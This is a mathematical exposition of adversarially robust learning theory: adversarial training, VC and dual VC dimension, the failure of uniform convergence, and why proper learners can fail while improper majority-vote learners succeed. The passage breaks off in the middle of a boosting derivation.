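# Provably robust learning without uniform convergence

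## Robust learning: the goal, adversarial training and the terms needed

Adversarially robust learning means training a classifier to keep giving the right answer when an attacker slightly alters its inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. The usual method in practice is adversarial training, which fits a neural network to attacked versions of its training examples. Theorists at first justified this method by uniform convergence, an argument that low error on the training data implies low error on new data. A 2019 result showed that this argument fails for some very simple families of classifiers, and researchers have since looked for learning procedures whose guarantees don't depend on it.

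### From one attacked image to the robust risk

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising each number in the image would increase or decrease the loss (the error score used in training) of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They then shifted every number by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss. This shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so a person cannot see it. GoogLeNet's label still changed, from "panda" to "gibbon" according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

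Such small shifts can matter to a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the p numbers in the input and classifies by the sum's sign. If each number shifts by r in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by r times p times the average size of a weight. This total grows with p, which is about 150,000 for a colour image 224 pixels square, even though no single number moves by more than r. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail for the same reason. This is a hypothesis, but the ease with which their one-step attack worked on several kinds of network supports it.

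A general statement of the goal must specify what the attacker may do. The perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of altered inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. For images, U(x) is usually the set of all z that differ from x by at most r in every coordinate. But U can be any rule for which U(x) is never empty. For example, U(x) could be a list of k rotated copies of an image, or the pictures of a traffic sign with a small sticker on it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions the sticker as an attack on self-driving cars.

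Take a classifier f and an example (x, y), where y is the correct label. The theory mostly deals with two labels, +1 and −1. The robust loss of f on this example is 1 if some z in U(x) has f(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. Such a z is a witness to the error. The robust risk is the average of this loss over fresh examples, or in other words the probability that the attacker can find a witness:

R(f) = Pr[ f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]

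When U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. With larger sets it is a much stricter measure. A classifier that labels 99% of the points in every U(x) correctly can still have a robust risk of 1, because the attacker picks the alteration after seeing the classifier and needs only one that the classifier gets wrong.

The training data, by contrast, are m clean examples, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution as the future ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, stress that this problem differs from learning from a corrupted training set. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise distinguishes evasion, an attack at test time and the only kind considered here, from poisoning, an attack on the training data.

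### Adversarial training

Let H be the class of classifiers under consideration, for example all networks of one architecture. The obvious way to look for a member of H with low robust risk is to choose one with as few robust errors as possible on the training sample S = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ). This is robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM:

ĥ = a member h of H that minimizes R(h; S), where R(h; S) = (1/m) Σᵢ max over z in U(xᵢ) of 1[h(z) ≠ yᵢ]

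The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. When U(x) = {x}, this becomes ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the classifier with the lowest training error.

Nobody can carry out RERM exactly for a neural network. The set U(xᵢ) is usually infinite, and a count of errors has no useful slope for an optimizer to follow. Adversarial training gets around both difficulties approximately. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its now standard form, a minimization with a maximization inside it:

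minimize over θ: the average over i of [ max over z in U(xᵢ) of L(θ, z, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L is a surrogate loss, a smooth replacement for the error count. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two labels, an error means that the correct label got a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least ln 2, about 0.69. A small worst-case cross-entropy therefore implies few robust errors, though the converse need not hold.

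Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. The inner step searches for a bad alteration of each example in the current batch by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point z in U(x) and repeats the update

z ← Π( z + α · sign(∇L(θ, z, y)) )

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the input, α is a step size, and Π brings the point back into U(x) if the step has left it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a permitted change of 8 per pixel value. On the handwritten digits of MNIST they used 40 steps. The outer step then updates the weights by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with the altered inputs in place of the original ones. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, makes this a legitimate descent direction if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum exact. Neither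 condition holds for the networks in question, but in the experiments the loss on attacked examples fell steadily anyway.

The inner search can only underestimate the true maximum, so a network may look more robust on its training set than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single gradient step and a large permitted change, the network fitted the narrow range of alterations that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD. The multi-step search did much better. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several examples, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledge that it cannot rule out isolated ones.

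Theorists set these imperfections aside and treat RERM as a procedure that one can call. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe RERM as a formalization of adversarial training. Each run of RERM on a sample is a RERM call, and theorists measure the amount of training by the number of calls.

### What a learning guarantee promises

A learner is a procedure that turns a sample into a classifier. It can't be guaranteed to succeed every time, because the sample is random, or to return a perfect classifier, because the sample is finite. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning therefore permits an error of up to ε and a probability of failure of up to δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, a learner must return a classifier with robust risk of at most 5% for at least 99% of the samples it might receive.

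The sample complexity is the smallest m at which some learner can keep this promise for every data distribution. It may depend on H, U, ε and δ, but not on the distribution, which the learner does not know. The exact promise comes in two versions:

- In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must reach R(ĥ) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- In the agnostic setting there need be no such classifier. The learner competes with the best that H has to offer and must reach R(ĥ) ≤ inf R(h) + ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ, where the infimum runs over all h in H.

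It also matters whether a learner is proper or improper. A proper learner must return a member of H, whereas an improper one may return a predictor outside H. Suppose H consists of the intervals on a line, each of which labels the points inside it +1 and all others −1. The majority vote of the intervals [0, 10], [0, 1] and [9, 10] is +1 on [0, 1] and on [9, 10] but −1 in between, so it is not an interval. A learner that returns this vote is improper, even though the vote uses only members of H. RERM is proper by definition, and adversarial training is proper when it returns a single network of the chosen architecture.

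### VC dimension, its dual and the Sauer lemma

How much data a learner needs depends on how rich the class H is, and the usual measure is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. H shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

The simplest example is the class of thresholds on a line, where the classifier with threshold a gives +1 to every x ≥ a and −1 to the rest. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold gives +1 to the left point and −1 to the right one, so d = 1. Intervals shatter two points but never three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d = 2.

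The dual VC dimension d* exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of answers occurs at some point. Take two thresholds a < b. A point to the left of both gets the answers (−, −), one between them gets (+, −), and one to the right of both gets (+, +). No point gets (−, +), so d* = 1 for thresholds. Two partly overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, since some points lie in neither, some in both, some in only the first, and some in only the second. Three intervals would need to produce eight patterns, but their six endpoints cut the line into at most seven stretches, so d* = 2 for intervals.

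The two dimensions agree in these examples, but in general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this bound. Montasser (2026) notes in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the gap is much smaller for many natural classes: d* = d for halfspaces (linear classifiers), and d* is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units. The dual dimension matters because several robust learners return votes, and d* governs how many voters are enough to imitate a much larger vote at every point at once.

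A finite VC dimension also limits the number of ways in which H can label a large set of points. By the Sauer lemma, the number of different labelings of n points, for n ≥ d ≥ 1, is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n, and e is 2.718…. Ten points have 1,024 conceivable labelings. Thresholds produce 11 of them and intervals 56, which is exactly what the sum allows for d = 1 and d = 2. The count grows only polynomially in n, while the number of conceivable labelings doubles with every added point.

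### Why low training error is normally enough

In ordinary learning, without an attacker, the training error of a classifier chosen in advance is a reliable estimate of its true error. By a standard bound, the chance that the two differ by more than ε on m examples is at most 2·exp(−2mε²), which is below one in a hundred million for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. But ERM uses the data to choose its classifier, and among very many candidates a few may have low training error by luck.

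Uniform convergence removes this worry by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H has a training error within ε of its true error. For a finite class, the proof adds up the chances of failure for each classifier. For an infinite class, it compares the training sample with an imagined second sample of the same size, so only the behaviour of H on 2m points matters. By the Sauer lemma, H has at most polynomially many behaviours on those points. Each has an exponentially small chance of failure, so the total chance is small when m is large. A sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough.

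To see why ERM then works, let ĥ be the classifier in H with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error. The true error of ĥ is at most its training error plus ε, its training error is at most that of h*, and the training error of h* is at most its true error plus ε. So the true error of ĥ is at most 2ε above that of h*.

This argument works for any kind of error, so it also justifies RERM if uniform convergence holds for the robust loss. That requires a small VC dimension for the robust loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that records on which examples (x, y) h makes a robust error. The dimension is small for thresholds when U(x) is the set of points within distance r of x. As the threshold a moves along the line, the robust loss on any one example changes at a single value of a, so two examples give at most three of the four patterns and the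 robust loss class again has VC dimension 1. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that in other cases this dimension is infinite even though d = 1, and the argument for RERM then fails.

### Two meanings of "provably robust"

The phrase "provably robust" has two meanings in machine learning. The guarantees above bound the robust risk of whatever classifier a learner returns, before anyone has seen the data. A robustness certificate proves that one trained classifier gives the same label everywhere in some region around one input x.

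Randomized smoothing is a good example of certification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed one, g, whose label at x is the label that f gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x. Suppose f returns the top label with probability at least q₁ under this noise and every other label with probability at most q₂. Then g is constant at all points within Euclidean distance

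(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1 the radius is about 0.64. For a large network one can only estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate itself holds with a chosen high probability.

Such a certificate does not depend on how f was obtained, or on any class H or VC dimension. It shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers measure a whole classifier by its certified accuracy on held-out data with known labels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines this as the share of validation inputs for which a verifier proves robustness, and also reports the share that withstood a strong attack. The second share is always at least as large as the first, because an input with a proof of robustness withstands every permitted attack,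 while one that survives the tested attack may still be vulnerable to another.

With enough held-out data, certified accuracy bounds the robust risk of that one classifier, but only after training, and the bound may be high. A learning guarantee establishes before training that the robust risk will be close to the best in H once m is large enough. It does not identify the inputs on which an attacker could still succeed.

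## 2018–2019: Where the uniform convergence argument works and where it fails

In 2018 several groups tried to prove that a classifier with few robust errors on its training data will make few on new data. They relied on uniform convergence, either of the robust loss itself or of a smooth replacement for it. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier guarantee that didn't rely on it. The approach works when the robust loss class has a small VC dimension, as it does when each input has only a few possible alterations, or for linear classifiers under the usual attacks. But a class with VC dimension 1 can have a robust loss class of any VC dimension, and in the worst case no method that returns a member of the class is then guaranteed to learn robustly.

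### From the robust loss class to a guarantee for RERM

The robust loss of a fixed classifier is either 0 or 1 on each example, so the argument for ordinary learning still works with d replaced by v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class. If v is finite, a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for uniform convergence of the robust loss, and RERM then returns a classifier whose robust risk is at most 2ε above the best in H.

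Montasser gives the bound in this form, which is linear in v. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, had proved a slightly weaker version, with v·log(v/ε) in place of v, and remarked that a standard technique improves it. To show why the ordinary theory carries over, they replace each h with a "corrupted" classifier that outputs +1 at x if h is +1 on all of U(x), −1 if h is −1 on all of U(x), and otherwise a third symbol that counts as wrong whatever the label is. The ordinary error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust risk of h. So robust learning of H is ordinary learning of the corrupted class, and the usual proofs apply with v, which they call the adversarial VC dimension, in place of d.

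None of this determines how large v is. People usually know d, or can estimate it, so the useful results bound v in terms of d.

### At most k alterations per input

Suppose the attacker has at most k alterations of each input to choose from. A short count then bounds v. Take n examples that the robust loss class shatters. Their perturbation sets contain at most kn points altogether, and the labels that h gives to those points determine its robust loss on all n examples. So there are at most as many loss patterns as there are labelings of kn points by H, and by the Sauer lemma that is at most (ekn/d)^d. Shattering requires all 2ⁿ patterns, so

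2ⁿ ≤ (ekn/d)^d, or equivalently n/d ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂(n/d).

When n/d is at least 4, log₂(n/d) is at most half of n/d, which leaves n/d ≤ 2·log₂(ek). When n/d is below 4, the same inequality holds anyway for k ≥ 2, because its right-hand side is then at least 4.8. Hence

v ≤ 2d·log₂(ek),

and RERM needs a sample of order (d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε². With d = 10 and a thousand alterations per input, v is at most 228.

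Montasser includes a version of this proof in his thesis and credits the d·log k bound to a 2022 paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Their 2018 paper, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, had a much larger bound, which gave a sample size of order (d·k·log k + log(1/δ))/ε². In the example above, their 2018 bound on v would be about 231,000. It is larger because they treat the first alteration of every input as one learning problem, the second alteration as another, and so on, and then multiply together the numbers of patterns in the k problems. This allows a different classifier in each problem, although a single classifier has to label all k alterations.

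Attias and colleagues propose an improper learner that plays a game in rounds against an attacker, who keeps a set of weights on the alterations of each training example. In each round, an ordinary ERM procedure finds the member of H with the lowest weighted error, and the attacker then raises the weights of the alterations that this classifier gets wrong. After at least 4m·log(k)/ε² rounds, a classifier drawn at random from those found is within ε of the best possible mixture on the training sample. The generalization bound does not depend on the learner being improper. It covers single members of H as well as mixtures, so, as Montasser and colleagues point out, it justifies RERM equally well. The only benefit of the mixture is that the learner can use ordinary ERM instead.

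### Linear classifiers under norm-bounded attacks

The perturbation sets that people use in practice are balls, which contain infinitely many points, so the count above gives no bound for them. For linear classifiers, however, Cullina and colleagues proved that v = p + 1 when U(x) is a ball of fixed radius in any of the usual norms. This is the ordinary VC dimension of linear classifiers with p inputs, so the attacker doesn't change the order of the sample size.

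The upper bound has a short proof. A linear classifier gives x the sign of a·x − b, where a is a vector of p weights. The attacker can shift x within the ball to lower y(a·x − b) by up to s. (If each coordinate can move by r, then s is r times the sum of the weights' absolute values.) The classifier is therefore robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when y(a·x − b) > s. The proof works because s depends on the weights but is the same for every example.

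Now take any p + 2 examples. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, −1) lie in a space of only p + 1 dimensions, so there are coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, with which they add up to zero. It follows that

Σᵢ cᵢ · yᵢ(a·xᵢ − b) = 0

for every linear classifier. By flipping all the signs if necessary, we can make the positive coefficients add up to at least as much as the absolute values of the negative ones. Suppose some classifier were robustly correct on exactly the examples with positive coefficients. These examples would contribute more than s times the sum of the positive coefficients, and the rest could take away at most s times the sum of the others. The total would be above zero, which is a contradiction. So every set of p + 2 examples has a loss pattern that no linear classifier produces, and v ≤ p + 1. For the other direction, take p + 1 points in general position and spread them far enough apart that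 shifts of size r are negligible.

Cullina and colleagues allow any closed, convex and symmetric set of shifts, and for some of these sets v is below p + 1. For example, if the attacker can change j of the coordinates without limit, v drops to p + 1 − j, because a classifier that puts any weight on those coordinates is always wrong. Montasser and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which H contains every possible classifier, so d is infinite, and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then be robustly correct, and one example is enough to choose between them. A stronger attacker raises the lowest achievable robust risk, but can make it easier to find a classifier that achieves it.

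### Bounds for surrogate losses

Adversarial training minimizes a smooth surrogate loss, so a bound on the count of robust errors doesn't quite describe it. For real-valued losses, theorists usually measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity. Assign a random sign σᵢ = ±1 to each of the m examples, and look for the member f of the class whose losses correlate best with the signs:

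Radₘ = average over the signs of [ max over f of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

If even the best f has a correlation close to zero, the class is too limited to fit noise. Attias and colleagues use a standard theorem for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of every f exceeds its training average by at most 2·Radₘ + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

For linear classifiers, one can calculate how much the attacker adds to the complexity. Suppose the sum of the absolute weights, ‖a‖₁, is at most W, and the attacker can move each coordinate by at most r. The lowest value of y(a·z) the attacker can reach is y(a·x) − r·‖a‖₁. The surrogate is the ramp loss, which is 1 if this value is negative, 0 if it is above 1, and falls linearly in between. Its slope is at most 1 in absolute value, so by another standard result it doesn't increase the complexity. The extra term r·‖a‖₁ is the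 same for all examples, so it can correlate with the signs only through their average, whose typical size is 1/√m. The attack therefore adds at most rW/√m to the complexity, which shrinks at the same rate as the complexity without an attacker. The ramp loss is never smaller than the robust loss, so a low worst-case ramp loss on the training sample then implies a low robust risk.

Neural networks have no such formula for the worst alteration. Two 2018 papers, one by Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett and one by Khim and Loh, instead use what Montasser and colleagues call carefully constructed surrogate losses, for which uniform convergence can still be proved. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) also derives explicit sample sizes for training with a worst-case surrogate loss, which are of the same order as those needed without an attacker.

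A surrogate bound of this kind is weaker than the agnostic guarantee. It bounds the robust risk by the surrogate loss achieved in training plus a complexity term that depends on restrictions such as W. If every member of H has a high worst-case surrogate loss, the bound is of little use, even when some member makes no robust errors.

### One dimension for the class, any dimension for its robust losses

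For balls and general classes, v can be arbitrarily larger than d. Montasser credits the first example to Cullina and colleagues. Montasser and colleagues independently found another, which matters more for what follows because they could turn it into a proof that every proper learner can fail.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs on a line, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, and an attacker who can move an input by at most 1. The perturbation sets are the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11, and they don't overlap. The class has four classifiers, one for each string of two bits. A 1 in the first position means that the classifier errs somewhere near x₁, and a 1 in the second position that it errs somewhere near x₂. For each 1, the classifier gets a private point in the corresponding interval, which it labels −1 and which no other classifier uses. It labels everything else on the line +1. With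 0.3 and 0.6 as private points near x₁, and 10.3 and 10.6 near x₂, the labels are:

| Classifier | 0 (x₁) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 (x₂) | 10.3 | 10.6 | Robust loss on (x₁, +1) and (x₂, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0, 0 |
| h₁₀ | + | − | + | + | + | + | 1, 0 |
| h₀₁ | + | + | + | + | − | + | 0, 1 |
| h₁₁ | + | + | − | + | + | − | 1, 1 |

The last column contains all four patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. To check that H itself has VC dimension 1, take any two points on the line:

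- If one of them is nobody's private point, every classifier labels it +1, so H can't shatter the pair.
- If both are private points of the same classifier, as 0.6 and 10.6 are, all classifiers give them equal labels.
- If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1.

The same construction works for n inputs with disjoint perturbation sets. It uses 2ⁿ classifiers, and each perturbation set must have room for 2ⁿ⁻¹ private points, as a ball does. The three cases above still cover every pair of points, so d stays at 1, while the robust loss class shatters all n examples. If U(xᵢ) contains only xᵢ and the private points near it, then k = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so v is at least n = 1 + log₂(k − 1) even though d = 1. The factor log k in the bound for finite perturbation sets is therefore unavoidable.

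Uniform convergence fails badly in this class. Suppose the data are uniform over n = 10,000 such inputs, all labeled +1, and the learner has 100 examples. One classifier in H has a private point near every input missing from the sample and none near the inputs in it. Its robust training error is zero, but its robust risk is at least 99%. Its ordinary error is also zero, because every classifier in H labels the unaltered inputs correctly, so a test on clean data wouldn't reveal the high robust risk.

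### Why every proper learner fails

RERM might return that bad classifier, since it makes no robust errors on the sample. But another proper learner could avoid robust errors on these data by always returning the classifier whose bits are all 0, which has no private points. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues remove most of the class.

They fix a sample size m, carry out the construction with 3m inputs, and keep only the classifiers with exactly m ones among their 3m bits. Each remaining classifier is robustly wrong on m of the inputs and robustly correct on the other 2m. They then choose 2m of the inputs at random and make the data distribution uniform over them, with every label +1. Exactly one classifier in the class has zero robust risk on this distribution, the one whose private points all lie near the m inputs left out. The learner has to identify those m inputs from only m examples.

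When m = 1, there are three inputs and three classifiers, each of which errs near a different input. The data are uniform over two of the inputs, and the learner sees one of them, say x₁. The other is equally likely to be x₂ or x₃. If the learner returns the classifier that errs near x₂, the robust risk is 1/2 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the classifier that errs near x₃, while the one that errs near x₁ always has a robust risk of 1/2. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 whichever classifier the learner returns.

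The same figure holds for every m. Suppose the learner has seen s different inputs, where s is at most m. All choices of the 2m inputs that include those s are still equally likely. An input that the learner hasn't seen therefore belongs to the data distribution with probability (2m − s)/(3m − s), which is at least 1/2, and one that it has seen certainly does. The returned classifier is robustly wrong on m inputs, and each of these adds 1/(2m) to its robust risk if it belongs to the distribution. So

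expected robust risk ≥ m · (1/2) · 1/(2m) = 1/4.

This is an average over random choices of the distribution, so at least one distribution must give an expected robust risk of 1/4 or more. Let q be the probability, over samples from that distribution, that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. Since the robust risk is never above 1, its expectation is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This bound must be at least 1/4, so q is at least 1/7.

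A lemma by Montasser and colleagues shows that for every m there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 such that any proper learner with m examples has, for some distribution, a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk. The proof doesn't limit the learner's computing time or its knowledge of H and U. The learner fails because the examples don't contain the information it needs.

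An improper learner, by contrast, can easily succeed by taking the majority vote of any three classifiers in the class. Each private point belongs to only one classifier, so at most one of the three outputs −1 at any point. The majority vote is therefore +1 everywhere and makes no robust errors on any of these distributions. A proper learner can't return this constant +1 classifier because the class doesn't contain it.

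### One class that no sample size is enough for

So far the class depends on m, and a learner with many more examples could learn it. The main negative theorem needs a single class that is bad for every sample size. Montasser and colleagues build it by placing infinitely many of these constructions side by side. Group 1 has 3 inputs, group 2 has 6, and group m has 3m, all with disjoint perturbation sets. H is the union of the classifiers from all groups.

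A plain union would again let the learner succeed. A classifier from group 5 has no private points near the inputs of group 8, so it would be perfectly robust there, and the learner could return it when the data come from group 8. To prevent this, the construction makes every classifier label the inputs of all other groups as −1. A classifier from the wrong group is then wrong on every example, so it is worse than any classifier in the right group.

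This change adds new −1 labels, so one has to check again that d is at most 1. An original input gets +1 from the classifiers of its own group and −1 from all others. A private point gets −1 from its owner and +1 from everyone else. Two points can then be related in the following ways, and in each of them some pattern of labels never occurs:

- Two inputs from the same group always get equal labels.
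- Two inputs from different groups never both get +1, because no classifier belongs to both groups.
- Two private points with the same owner always get equal labels, and two with different owners never both get −1.
- An input and a private point whose owner comes from the input's own group never both get −1.
- If the owner comes from another group, the pattern of +1 for the input and −1 for the private point is impossible.

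For any sample size m, a proper learner fails on a distribution over the inputs of group m. So no finite sample is enough for proper robust learning, even in the realizable setting, although the class has VC dimension 1.

This theorem applies to RERM and to every other learner that outputs a single classifier in H. It still applies if the learner minimizes cross-entropy or another surrogate loss, penalizes large weights, stops training early, or uses held-out data to choose among several trained classifiers. Finding the worst perturbation exactly during training doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the perturbation sets perfectly.

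In the theorem, though, the distribution is chosen after the sample size, which matters for interpreting the result. Each of these distributions has finitely many possible inputs, and a learner that has seen all of them can identify the perfectly robust classifier. But no sample size set in advance from H, U, ε and δ alone is guaranteed to be enough.

Finite perturbation sets limit how badly proper learners can fail. The class for a sample of 10 needs about ten million private points in each of its 30 perturbation sets. More generally, Montasser and colleagues note that the construction shows proper learners sometimes need a number of examples proportional to log k, regardless of VC dimension. The d·log k bound shows that RERM never needs much more than that.

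### Natural classes, natural attacks and neural networks

The attack is realistic, since the perturbation sets are ordinary balls of a fixed radius, but the classifiers are artificial. Each one labels a few isolated points −1 only so that it can be distinguished from the others, and nobody would train such a classifier on purpose. Proper learning might therefore still be safe for reasonable classes.

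*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that proper robust learning can fail even for a reasonable class. The class is bounded halfspaces, which are linear classifiers in two or more dimensions whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. The paper constructs perturbation sets for which every proper learner has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust risk.

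The construction starts from a sphere around the origin with a radius slightly larger than W. The boundary of every classifier in the class cuts this sphere, so every classifier labels some points on the sphere +1. If the radius is close enough to W, some classifiers label only a tiny cap of the sphere +1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divide the sphere into patches, one for each way to choose m out of 3m examples, with each patch large enough to contain such a cap. The perturbation set of example i is the union of all patches whose choice includes i, and the correct label is always −1.

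Any classifier in the class labels some point +1. This point lies in a patch that belongs to the perturbation sets of m examples, so the classifier is robustly wrong on all m. But for each patch there is a classifier whose +1 labels on the sphere all fall inside that patch, and it is robustly correct on the other 2m examples. The rest of the counting argument is the same as before. For m = 2 there are 15 patches, and each of the six perturbation sets consists of five of them. For m = 10 there are about 30 million, and each set consists of a third of them, scattered over the sphere. Each sample size uses a sphere of a different radius. The argument needs the limit W, because without it a classifier's boundary could lie entirely off the sphere, with the whole sphere labeled −1.

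These perturbation sets do not resemble small changes to an input, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say they are unlikely to represent any practical attack. With balls of a fixed radius, the same halfspaces have v ≤ p + 1 and RERM works. Neither result covers a natural class together with a natural attack, because Montasser and colleagues use an odd class and Bhattacharjee and colleagues use an odd attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave open which conditions on the class and attack would make RERM succeed, but they recover proper learning for a more tolerant version of the goal.

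For neural networks, the theorem shows that a finite VC dimension is not by itself a reason to trust adversarial training, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails for any particular architecture. An outright impossibility of the kind above can't occur for digital images and a class of finite VC dimension, because a digital image has only finitely many alterations. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to 8 in either direction, it can take at most 17 values. So k is at most 17 to the power of 3,072, whose binary logarithm is about 12,557. By the bound for finite perturbation sets, v is at most about 25,000 times d, and RERM eventually learns.

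This is of little practical use, because the bound on v exceeds the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 even for d = 2, and networks have far larger VC dimensions. The true value of v for a given architecture could be much smaller than the bound, as it is for linear classifiers, or close to it. Practitioners observe that robust accuracy is worse on test data than on training data, and Schmidt and co-authors proved in 2018 that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning for one family of distributions. Both facts are compatible with a failure of uniform convergence, but neither shows that a proper learner must do worse than an improper one. Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 whether such a gap exists for any network class of practical interest, such as a fixed architecture with a limit on the size of its weights.

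## 2019: The first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension

The 2019 paper that proved that proper learners can fail also gives an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. This learner runs RERM on many small parts of the sample and returns a majority vote of some of the resulting classifiers. Montasser and colleagues justify it by sample compression, since a few training examples are enough to rebuild the vote. Their guarantee requires a sample size that can be exponential in d, and the learner is far too slow to run, but the result showed that finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning.

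### Fixing the altered point before looking at the classifier

The proof rests on an idea that also underlies the later results. In the particularly clean version from Montasser's 2026 paper, we choose one altered point φ(x) from U(x) for every input x before seeing any data. We then check only whether a classifier h is right at φ(x) and ignore the rest of U(x).

This is an ordinary learning problem. On n examples, the errors of h depend only on the labels it gives to φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so the Sauer lemma limits the number of error patterns just as it does without an attacker, and the VC dimension is still at most d. If RERM returns a classifier with no robust errors on the sample, that classifier is right on all of U(xᵢ) for every training example, including φ(xᵢ). By the standard theory for the realizable setting, a sample of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε is then enough that, with high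 probability, every robustly consistent classifier in H errs at φ(x) for at most a fraction ε of future examples.

This doesn't bound the robust risk, because a real attacker chooses the altered point after seeing the classifier. In the class with private points, for example, RERM may return the classifier that errs near every input the sample missed. A list φ fixed in advance could contain that classifier's private points, but RERM can return that classifier only if the sample misses all the inputs near those points. For most samples, it would return a different classifier, whose private points are not on the list.

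A majority vote errs at a point z only if at least half of the voters err at z, so an attacker has to find a single point that fools many classifiers at once. Such points are rare when RERM has trained the classifiers on different samples. In the 2019 learner, the weights on the altered points are fixed before each new voter is chosen, so ordinary VC theory guarantees that a good voter exists.

### Building the vote

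In the realizable setting, the learner first needs a suitable size n for its subsamples. Consider any distribution over labeled points that some classifier in H labels perfectly. For some n of order d, if n points are drawn from this distribution, there is a positive chance that every classifier in H that is right on all of them has an error of at most 1/3. A textbook bound shows that n = 60d is enough.

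The learner runs RERM on every subset of n training examples. This gives at most (em/n)ⁿ candidate classifiers, each robustly correct on the n examples that produced it.

Next, the learner collects all altered points of all training examples, each with the label of the example it came from. No point can receive both labels, because some classifier in H classifies all of them correctly. The collection is usually infinite, so the learner keeps one representative from each group of points that share a label and that every candidate classifies the same way. For example, 100 candidate thresholds split a line into at most 101 intervals on which every candidate is constant, so one point per interval and label is enough.

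For general classes, the dual VC dimension limits the number of representatives. By the Sauer lemma with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, q candidates produce at most (eq/d\*)^(d\*) different patterns of answers. Since q is at most (em/n)ⁿ, the number M of representatives is finite, and ln M is of order d·d\*·log(m/d). Any vote of candidates that is right at every representative is also right at every altered point of every training example.

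The learner finds such a vote by boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one by concentrating on the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. It gives each representative a weight and looks for a candidate that is right on at least 2/3 of the total weight. Such a candidate always exists. If we treat the weights as a probability distribution, then by the choice of n there are n representatives such that every classifier in H that is right on them has a weighted error of at most 1/3. Each of these representatives is an alteration of some training example. The candidate that RERM produced from those training examples is right on all their alterations, including the n representatives, so its weighted error is at most 1/3.

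Suppose that all weights start at 1 and that, after each round, the learner multiplies the weight of every point that the chosen candidate got right by 0.85. At least 2/3 of the total weight shrinks by 15%, so the total falls by at least 10% per round and is at most M·0.9ᵀ after T rounds. A point that c of the T candidates got right has weight 0.85ᶜ, which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

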